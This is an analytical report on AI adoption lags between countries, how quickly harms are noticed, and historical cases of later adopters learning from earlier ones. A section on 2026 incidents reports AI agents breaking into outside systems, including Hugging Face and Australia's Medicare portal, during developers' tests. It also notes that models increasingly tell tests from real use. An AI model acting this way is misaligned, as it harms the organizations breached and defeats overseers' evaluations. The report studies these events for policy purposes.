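When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, people who have used the service for three years usually get the new model at about the same time as people who joined last week. Suppose Norway's clinics have used the record-writing program since 2023 and Peru's since 2026, and the developer releases a faulty version in 2027. Peru can't learn about this fault from Norway's experience with earlier versions. Peru may suffer less because fewer of its clinics use the program, but the harm starts on the same day in both countries. Adopting a program later therefore gives a country no lead time on harms that arrive with a new version, although using it less heavily may still help if the harm appears only where use is heavy.

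### Counting people who have tried AI

The fullest international figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with people who let Microsoft collect usage data, mostly from Windows computers, and count those who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They then scale the result up to the whole population:

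AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The last factor brings in people who use AI on their phones, and a further adjustment avoids counting anyone twice.

Microsoft published its latest figures in September 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reported the world and regional averages, and Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* and VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* reported many of the national figures. Microsoft's "Global North" and "Global South" are roughly the richer and poorer countries.

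| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 36.9% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 27.9% |
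| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The method has several weaknesses. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they divide the rest of their internet use. In countries where most people go online by phone, much of the estimate depends on this assumption. Where few people share their data, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the global average, which may make the country look more typical than it is. If people in a country share data at half the average rate, the global average gets half the weight. They also group small or poorly covered countries together, so Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five of their neighbours all have the same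 share, 7.6 per cent in early 2026.

The data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Forsal, a Polish business news site, notes that official Chinese statistics show much higher adoption than Microsoft's 16.4 per cent, and that Microsoft counts a single visit to any of 19 AI tools the same as daily use. The series is therefore best read as an estimate of how many people have tried AI recently, and it cannot show whether a country relies on AI.

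Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio hardly changed, with the North's share 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end. The gap in percentage points grew because both shares rose at about the same percentage rate and the North's started higher.

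Much of this gap reflects unequal internet access, which predates AI. In the North, 90.1 per cent of people have internet access, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South used AI in early 2026. On this measure, the North's adoption rate is about 1.3 times the South's, down from 1.8 times when everyone is counted. Many people in poorer countries do not use AI because they cannot get online, and some of them may start soon after they can.

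### How many months behind?

The percentages can be converted into usage lags, meaning how long ago the leading country had the share that the follower has now. The calculation treats each figure as measured at the middle of its period, which is the start of April 2025 for the first half of that year, the start of October for the second half, and mid-February and mid-May for the first two quarters of 2026.

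Take Vietnam and the United States. Vietnam reached 27.9 per cent in mid-May 2026. The American share rose from 26.3 to 28.3 per cent in the six months from April 2025, so it passed Vietnam's figure after

(27.9 − 26.3) / (28.3 − 26.3) × 6 = 4.8 months

That was in late August 2025, between eight and nine months before Vietnam. The same calculation for South Korea and Australia gives a lag that almost disappears:

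| Follower and leader | Follower's share | When the leader had it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and the United States | 27.9%, mid-May 2026 | late August 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
| South Korea and Australia | 37.1%, mid-February 2026 | about 10 October 2025 | 4 months |
| South Korea and Australia | 40.6%, mid-May 2026 | early May 2026 | about a week |

In the second half of 2025, AI adoption in South Korea was still below Australia's level six months earlier. South Korea closed almost all of the gap in two quarters.

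The lags are approximate. If each figure belongs to the end of its period instead, Vietnam's lag falls to about seven months and South Korea's in early 2026 to about three. Misra and colleagues also pooled data going back to late 2024 in their estimates for mid-2025, so the first American figure may reflect an earlier date than its label, which would make Vietnam's lag longer.

The series starts too late for the same calculation for Norway and Peru. Peru was at 16.4 per cent in early 2026, a level Norway had passed before the first figures. If mass use began with ChatGPT's release, little more than three years earlier, Peru's lag behind Norway was between about eleven months and a little over three years.

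The gap looks much larger when measured by how long Peru would take to reach Norway's early 2026 level of 48.6 per cent. Peru would need to gain another 32.2 percentage points, which would take about nine years at its average pace since the first half of 2025, or about seven at its most recent pace. Adoption often speeds up before it levels off, so both estimates may be too high.

Which figure is closer to L depends on how much use it takes for the harm to start. If a harm appears once about 15 per cent of adults use chatbots, Peru has already run out of lead time. If it appears only once about half of adults use them, Peru may have most of a decade. By the same forward measure, Vietnam is about ten months behind the United States, and the Global South is about four and a half years behind the Global North.

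### Fewer users, more delegation

User shares do not measure how much each person uses AI. Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, partly fill this gap. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million Claude conversations from August 2025. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria.

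By this measure, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much per head as Nigeria. In Microsoft's series, the share of people using AI was only about seven times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Claude may be less popular in Nigeria than other chatbots, but people in high-use countries may also use AI more often. In that case, the gap in how much people use AI may be much wider than the gap in how many use it.

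Appel and colleagues found, however, that people in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a complete task, whereas those in high-use countries more often worked through a task with it or asked it to explain something. The difference remained after they adjusted for the mix of tasks, which varies between countries. Coding, for example, made up more than half of use in India but about a third worldwide.

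This could shorten the lead time of a late adopter. Suppose half of Norway's clinics use the record-writing program and a doctor checks every record, while a tenth of Peru's clinics use it and nobody checks. Invented diagnoses may then harm patients in Peru first, even though Norway adopted the program earlier. However, the finding comes from one company's chatbot, Claude, and the few people who use it in a low-use country may differ from those who take it up later. The finding gives reason to doubt that user counts rank countries correctly by exposure, but it doesn't establish a different ranking.

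Overall, the share of Claude conversations in which people delegated a whole task with little discussion rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months.

Countries also differ in how people use AI. According to Infobae, people in the global North mostly look for information and recommendations, while learning stands out in the global South. VietNamNet reports that, compared with the global average, the share of use for self-study and new skills is 29.2 per cent higher in developing countries, and the share for homework and academic help is 32.3 per cent higher. If AI harms learning, poorer countries would have less time to respond than their number of users suggests.

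### When institutions start to depend on it

Most of the harms discussed so far depend on institutions relying on AI. A ministry that has replaced its clerks with AI cannot stop using it overnight, as a person who has asked a chatbot for a recipe can. Heavy personal use is enough for some harms, such as delusions encouraged by AI companions, so the number of users is a better guide to those.

Institutional dependence is much harder to measure. The surveys of firms that the OECD collects from national statistics offices mainly record whether a firm uses AI, so a company where one marketing employee uses it may count the same as one that could not operate without it. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78 per cent of companies used AI in at least one business function. At the time, Microsoft's series put the share of working-age people using AI at about 15 per cent. Neither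 figure shows what would happen if the AI stopped working.

The available evidence suggests that institutions usually adopt AI later than individuals. Taiwan ranked 20th in Microsoft's figures for early 2026, but Jing (2026) reports in *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds* that workers there are adopting AI faster than their employers are planning for it. Appel and colleagues suggest one reason. To use AI for complicated work, a firm has to give it the right background information, which may require an expensive overhaul of the firm's data and organization. A country whose hospitals still keep paper records would need to do more of this work than one with a national database.

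The United Arab Emirates' government aims within two years to deliver half of federal services through AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). It plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with these agents, and 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi already have Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If the government meets its target, other countries will be able to see how a state runs when AI does much of its routine work.

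The Emirates would be a useful early example for government services but not for every sector. The United States ranks 21st in Microsoft's figures, yet American companies make many of the leading models and may well depend on AI sooner in software or finance. A different country may lead in each sector, so a late adopter would have to watch several at once. The leaders in Microsoft's figures also mostly have small populations, which makes them poor places to spot rare harms. Of the top five in the second quarter of 2026, only France has more than about 12 million people.

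Software development shows how quickly trial can turn into heavy use. Microsoft counted 83,000 completed code changes associated with AI agents on the GitHub platform in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. These are worldwide totals that grew from a very low base, and they do not show how many firms now depend on the agents or how the growth was spread across countries. But programmers everywhere use the same platform and can install the same tools. If other professions take up AI in this way, a country eight months behind another would have very little of the other's experience to learn from.

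Software may be a special case, because programmers already work on computers and can test what an agent produces. Hospitals, courts and tax offices have more to reorganize, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades. Their view makes a long gap between countries more plausible, since institutions differ more from one country to another than phones do. The gap could be shorter if future systems can do a clerk's job without the office having to reorganize. Much of the gap in how intensively countries used older technologies came from the cost of equipment, skills and reorganization, and such systems would reduce the cost of skills and reorganization.

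The gap between countries is therefore closing by some measures but not others. Gaps in availability are already short, and the main one left, the quality of AI in other languages, is shrinking. Some countries are catching up within months in the number of people who have tried AI, but the poorer half of the world remains roughly as far behind the richer half in relative terms. The gap in how much institutions depend on AI matters most to the argument, but nobody has measured it well enough to show a trend. It will probably widen further before it narrows, because a few governments and firms are now moving beyond trials and most have hardly begun.

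On this evidence, the first premise, that countries are far apart in adopting AI, is fairly safe for countries such as Peru or Ethiopia compared with Norway or the Emirates. It is much weaker among rich countries and for fast followers such as Vietnam. These countries may have less than a year's warning of any harm that comes from ordinary personal use, and they can count on more only where their institutions adopt AI more slowly than their citizens do.

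## How soon harm in the first countries is noticed

The argument's second premise is that harm shows first in the countries that adopt early and that people there notice it. For this to hold, the harm has to occur there first, someone has to detect it, and someone has to publicly attribute it to AI. Any of these steps can fail with Norway's record-writing program. The harm may occur in Peru first if doctors there check fewer of the records. If the wrong records look like ordinary clerical errors, people may not detect a pattern. A hospital that does detect one may blame overworked staff, or find the real cause and settle with the patients privately.

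Detection can be very slow if people see only a total. Suppose the program seriously injures ten Norwegian patients a year, and the same group of patients already suffers about 400 similar injuries a year from other causes. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the yearly total will often move by 20 for no reason at all. After n years the program has added 10n injuries, while the random variation has grown to 20√n. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be at least twice the random variation before anyone takes it seriously, which here requires

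10n ≥ 2 × 20√n

Noticing the harm takes 16 years, but one year would be enough if the program injured 40 patients a year. If someone appoints an auditor who can trace individual injuries to the program, the auditor needs far less time in either case.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1998

People noticed the harm from asbestos early but took decades to agree on the cause. Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that the nine others in his workroom had all died at about 30. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial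 disease. That same year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles, with as little effect.

Asbestos causes several diseases, and the delay was different for each:

| Disease | Early report | Cause accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) | 1898 | 1930, by a British government inquiry | 32 years |
| Lung cancer | 1932 | 1938, by the German authorities | 6 years |
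| Lung cancer | 1932 | about 1985, by the British government | about 53 years |
| Mesothelioma (cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) | 1940s | 1964, by most experts | about 20 years |

Some of the delay came from how slowly the diseases develop. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma takes about 40. Smoking also made the cause harder to identify. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50, so doctors could easily blame cigarettes for a worker's lung cancer.

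The 1930 inquiry also missed everyone who had left because they were ill, since it examined only current employees. Even among these, it found asbestosis in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the firm's directors tried to suppress the result.

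Gee and Greenberg use the term "latency lacuna" for a problem that recurs throughout this history. Evidence of a slow disease reflects conditions from decades earlier. By the time it appears, factories have become less dusty, and their owners can say that today's workers are safe, which nobody can disprove for another 20 to 40 years.

An AI program may be replaced before researchers can show that it causes harm. If they follow doctors who used the 2024 version of a program and publish evidence of harm in 2029, its maker can truthfully reply that nobody uses that version any more. The new version might cause the same harm, but it would take the researchers another five years to show it.

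In 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type still in use there. People were slow to notice the harm, but that explains only part of the delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when experts already accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, would have spared some 34,000 of the country's 52,600 victims. The Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concludes that authorities ignored even "loud and late" warnings.

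Asbestos is close to a worst case, since few AI harms should take 40 years to appear. A book about unheeded warnings also gives little idea of how many other warnings turned out to be wrong. Deane's readers in 1898 could not simply have believed every inspector who worried about dust, but they could have counted the deaths, as she suggested at the time.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Sudden failures should be easier to notice than slow diseases, especially when a computer keeps a log. In 2026 several AI developers admitted that their models had got into other organizations' computer systems while the developers were testing or training them. These four cases have fairly clear dates:

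| Developer and organization affected | Event | Developer knew | Made public | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 24 September | 98 days |
| Anthropic: three organizations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Google: three companies | May | late July | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |

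Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own models. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the discovery to 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about a problem it was investigating and the two companies realized they were looking at the same incident.

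Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In both accounts, Hugging Face acted before the two companies shared information. A fuller explanation came on 26 August, 46 days after the attack, when OpenAI's technical report and an outside analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research appeared, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

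Google did not detect its own cases. It learned of the May events in late July from Irregular, the firm running the tests. Google informed the three companies and the American authorities but chose not to tell the public, reasoning that its model had done no damage. It confirmed the events only when The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The public heard seven or eight weeks after Google did.

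### Ninety-eight days in Australia

The Medicare case is the most useful of the four, because it reached a national government and left a paper trail. Officials' emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament and summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, make it possible to divide up the 98 days:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed | 18 June to 12 August | up to 55 days |
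| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| OpenAI has told Australia but the public does not know | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

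The news was then slow to reach senior levels of government. The agency confirmed the problem on 15 September, rated its impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's adviser had suggested bringing in the Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". The minister was briefed on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications, but within a week the prime minister had ordered an urgent review.

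The agency's head of cybersecurity also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have had good reasons, since publicity can attract other intruders before anyone has fixed the weakness. But such agreements keep information about a harm inside the country that suffers it. Peru's government, for example, had no way of learning about the breach until Australia chose to announce it.

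### Would a foreign government have heard in time?

Once an incident is public, other governments can react within days. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face attack for Australian businesses and public bodies. An OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal five weeks before the notice, but the Directorate did not find out until seven and a half weeks after it.

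Publication took about three months or more in three of the four cases. If harm from national adoption took equally long to become public, Vietnam, which trails the United States in AI use by eight or nine months, would lose more than a third of its time to respond. South Korea would have no time left, because the delay would be many times longer than the week or so by which it trails Australia in AI use. Peru would still have most of its time.

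These comparisons are only suggestive, because all four incidents happened during developers' own tests or training runs and did not result from a country adopting AI. Australia's breach was spillover, so adopting AI later would not have prevented it.

National adoption could make harm slower or faster to notice. OpenAI could search its own records, which covered billions of runs, whereas evidence of invented diagnoses would be spread over thousands of clinics that may store it in different ways. But harm to patients could be noticed sooner because patients complain, doctors talk and journalists ask questions, while a model that misbehaves in an internal test may leave no victim who knows about it.

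The table is also biased towards incidents that came out quickly, since it cannot include any that nobody has discovered or disclosed. The average delay for all incidents is therefore probably longer than these four suggest. Four cases also don't show how often such incidents happen. Two of them came to light after the Hugging Face attack, once OpenAI had begun its review and Irregular had reported to Google, which suggests that the number of known incidents depends a good deal on how hard people look.

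### Young workers in the United States

A gradual harm has no obvious start date from which to measure how long it took to be noticed. The leading candidate for such a harm so far is the loss of entry-level jobs. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to compare young workers in occupations that AI can largely perform, such as programming and customer service, with other workers. They published their first results, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. In their update of August 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

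A relative gap in employment does not show how many jobs have been lost. A 19 per cent gap could mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell by 19 per cent while the comparison group's held steady, or that it held steady while the comparison group's grew by 23 per cent, since 100 is 19 per cent less than 123. A government would probably worry more about the first case, although new graduates would struggle to find work in exposed occupations in either case.

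The cause is also disputed. Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and remote work became common shortly before ChatGPT arrived. Beginners learn much of the job by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work at home may prefer to hire experienced people. It may also find that someone abroad can do a remote job for less. Either would produce a shortage of entry-level jobs in the same occupations, even without AI. American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which discouraged hiring in technology firms at about the same time.

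In their 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported that the pattern remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work. This is good evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation. But programming is one of the occupations left out, so the test does not show how much of the gap in programming is due to AI and how much to remote work. Both could have contributed. Researchers studying asbestos faced a similar difficulty, because asbestos and smoking could both have contributed to the disease they were studying.

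For Vietnam's government, it matters which explanation is correct because the remedies differ. If firms are using AI for tasks they once gave to beginners, the government could subsidize apprenticeships or change how universities train programmers. If remote work is to blame, it might encourage firms to bring new staff into the office. If the cause was high interest rates, the problem may pass without intervention. So far the American evidence justifies watching young people's employment closely, and perhaps preparing a policy, but it would be a weak basis for restricting AI.

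Vietnam could contribute its own evidence. If young workers there fell behind in exposed occupations only as AI use rose, several years after remote work had spread, AI would be a more likely cause than remote work. To use this test, Vietnam would have to start recording employment by age and occupation before the harm appeared. It would also have to count people whom firms never hired, such as graduates. A survey of firms' current staff would miss them, just as the 1930 inquiry missed workers who had left the asbestos factories.

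### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm.

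Uneven adoption can help late adopters avoid some harms if evidence from the first countries reaches them in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability that later appears in real use. This is a reason to expect more of the evidence to come after release. Bengio and colleagues also found little systematic data on how common or severe even well-documented harms are, such as AI-assisted scams.

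### Who has to report an incident?

A few laws now require AI developers to report incidents, which can shorten the time between a developer discovering a problem and a government learning of it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from January 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours.

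How soon harm is noticed depends largely on what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach of a statistics portal would probably fall outside it. The EU rules also have gaps. OpenAI confirmed in September that it had kept quiet about an incident involving a German wiki. The deadlines in the code did not cover that kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), which was published by a firm that sells training on AI rules.

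OpenAI has since made commitments that go beyond these laws. Under a framework released on 16 September, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. These include cases that affect a third party, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, so a foreign government may wait longest to learn of the incidents that most concern it. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Some cover cases discovered on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so OpenAI had known about those cases for 38 to 114 days before publishing them.

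A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee speed either. Services Australia, which waited so long to hear from OpenAI, must notify Australia's privacy regulator of serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors found the agency took 50 days or more to do so in 117 of 165 cases over seven years.

Even a prompt report may not help other countries. Developers in California report to a state office, which keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymized summaries. A government such as Peru's would learn from a summary that something had gone wrong, but might not learn which system was involved. These reporting duties also do little to reveal gradual harms, such as a fall in graduate hiring, which involve no single incident to report.

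## Whether later adopters learned from earlier ones in the past

Suppose Norway has traced the invented diagnoses to its record-writing program, banned the program and published the evidence. The argument from uneven adoption then depends on its third premise, that countries adopting later draw the right lesson from Norway's experience.

Peru might follow Norway for two quite different reasons. Its health ministry may have studied the Norwegian evidence and concluded that Peruvian patients face the same danger. Or its ministers may not want to explain on television why Peru still allows a program that Norway has banned. Political scientists call the first *learning* and the second *imitation*, or emulation. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what Peru would do if the Norwegian ban failed, perhaps because tired doctors went back to writing records by hand and made even more mistakes. For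 a government that learns,

P(Peru bans | the ban worked in Norway) > P(Peru bans | the ban failed in Norway)

where each P is the chance that Peru copies the ban, given the result. For a government that merely imitates, the two chances are equal.

Imitation still protects people if the first country happened to be right. But an imitator copies mistakes as readily as good decisions, and it may act before there are any results to study.

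### Leaded petrol: five decades of warnings

In the 1920s American companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop fuel from igniting too early in engines ("knocking"). Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace the warnings about leaded petrol back to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist of General Motors, admitted in reply to an official enquiry that the company had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

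By 1925 about a dozen workers at the plants that made the lead additive for petrol had died. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, on terms that let its maker, Ethyl Corporation, comment on and approve the drafts. The bureau reported no risk to the public. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was right, and the United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years later.

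For several decades nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it paid. Other countries therefore had little independent evidence to learn from, even though the United States had adopted the fuel first and had by far the most experience with it. In these years the second premise was more of a problem than the third.

When governments did act, health was only part of the reason. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*, the US Environmental Protection Agency required companies in 1973 to produce unleaded petrol because lead ruined catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust fumes. The phase-out of lead began in 1976. Newell and Rogers, who studied the American programme, list growing awareness of the harm to health among its causes, along with the new cars sold from the 1975 model year.

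New Zealand started to reduce the lead in its petrol in 1986, fourteen years after the EPA's first regulatory moves. By then it could draw on extensive foreign research. A study that followed New Zealand children over several years also found evidence of harm, but it apparently had little or no effect on policy. The plan for a national survey of lead in people's blood came from the Ministry of Energy, which even suggested what a desirable average might be. New Zealand had a capable government that could read the American research in its own language, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the delay.

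### Why did late starters finish faster?

Japan was the first country to eliminate leaded petrol. Our World in Data dates its ban to 1986, while Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* gives 1983. The United States followed in 1996 and the European Union in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *The Fuels Campaign*. That was at least 35 years after Japan.

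In 2006, the economist Hank Hilton compared national lead phase-outs and found that countries that started late took relatively little time to finish. Some early starters took decades, while some late starters took only months. Late starters gained much of their speed from "giant steps", meaning that they made at least one very large cut within two years. Hilton concluded that they probably moved faster and took giant steps because they had learned from their predecessors how to get rid of lead quickly.

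This is the most encouraging evidence for the third premise, but there are other ways to explain it.

Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. When Hilton published his comparison, a country that had started phasing out leaded petrol in 2000 could have finished only if it took six years or less. A slower country would still have been selling it. A comparison that does not allow for these unfinished cases will make late starters look faster than they were.

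Technology had also changed. By the 1990s carmakers in rich countries were routinely fitting catalytic converters, and a country that imported those cars, new or second-hand, needed unleaded petrol to run them properly. Newell and Rogers mention that some older cars needed a little lead to avoid valve-seat problems, so the change became easier as those cars were scrapped.

Unleaded petrol had also become easier to buy. Leaded petrol fell from more than half the world market in 1996 to a negligible share by 2007, Fuels & Lubes reports. The Pacific island Nauru has imported unleaded petrol since 1999 because it was cheaper, according to UNEP. A small country that imports all its fuel can change suppliers with the next tanker, whereas the United States had to convert a whole refining industry. The small country's switch would count as a giant step, but it could make that switch on price alone,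 without learning from earlier adopters.

Still, cheaper fuel and newer cars cannot explain everything. UNEP asked governments what share of their petrol was leaded between 1995 and 2001. In every African country that answered, except Egypt and Morocco, all petrol sold was still leaded in the latest year it reported. By then, American drivers had been without leaded petrol for about five years. In the early 2000s, 25 sub-Saharan countries agreed to phase it out, and by 2006 the whole region had stopped using it. Prices and car fleets don't usually change that much in five years.

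The help available did change. A guide that the EPA published for other governments in 1999 describes countries where politicians had already decided to eliminate lead but officials did not know which substitutes to use, what the change would cost or how it would affect refineries and cars. In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded petrol, UNEP helped set up a partnership with companies and campaigners, which supported 86 of those countries. NRDC, an American environmental group and one of the founders, recalls in *Getting the Lead Out* that the partners gave technical advice and helped each country draw up guidelines and a timetable.

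Some governments needed little persuasion. Benin's former environment minister, Luc Gnacadja, told National Geographic that a single briefing led him to act, and he soon banned leaded petrol. The briefing put the lost earnings caused by the fuel at 1.2 per cent of GDP.

UNEP and NRDC have an interest in crediting their own partnership, but the timing in Africa and the EPA's account of what was holding governments back both support their claim. It is likely that late starters learned from earlier ones *how* to remove lead, and that cheap unleaded petrol and new cars made those methods easy to apply. There is much less evidence that they learned early *whether* to remove it.

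That distinction matters because most of the harm happened before the late starters began phasing out lead. Suppose one country phases out lead at a steady pace from 1976 to 1996, roughly the American dates, and a second does so from 2002 to 2006. From 1976 on, the first country uses as much lead as in 10 years of full use. The second uses as much as in 28, because it continues full use for 26 years and then uses the equivalent of 2 more years' worth during its phase-out. It phases out lead five times as fast but still has almost three times the exposure. The real difference may be smaller, since poorer countries had fewer cars in the 1970s, but a faster phase-out could hardly make up for starting about 25 years later.

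Learning shortened the enforcement part of the response time, R, but did little to shorten the rest. Leaded petrol was also in a sense a compounding harm, because lead builds up in soil and the damage to a child's brain is mostly permanent. A country that banned it quickly in 2005 could do very little for people who had been exposed as children in 1985.

### Medicines that some countries withdrew and others kept

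Medicines might seem an easier case, because most countries have a regulator that watches for side effects, and the evidence appears in journals that any of them can read.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched medical literature, World Health Organization (WHO) records and the websites of regulators for medicines that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn because of side effects. Nearly all the first withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013. The table gives the median delays at each stage:

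| Stage | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of a side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal anywhere | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal anywhere | 18 years | 10 years |

(The first two rows do not add up to the third because medians, unlike averages, need not add up.) The delays varied widely, and for a quarter of all the products, at least 15 years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal.

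Doctors and researchers have become quicker to report side effects, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement in how quickly anyone acted on those reports. Early reports did not lead to early withdrawals either. In about 71 per cent of cases, the best available evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Such reports rarely prove that the drug caused the harm, so the regulators' hesitation is not surprising.

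These figures cover only the first country to act. To learn from that country, others would have to follow it, and for most products at least some did not. Only 43 of the 462 products (9 per cent) left the market worldwide, and another 179 (39 per cent) left it in a single country.

Some countries that did not withdraw a drug may never have approved it, so they cannot all be counted as having failed to learn. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on which countries had approved each product. A drug sold only in Sweden and withdrawn there would be among the 39 per cent withdrawn in only one country, even though no other country was exposed to it.

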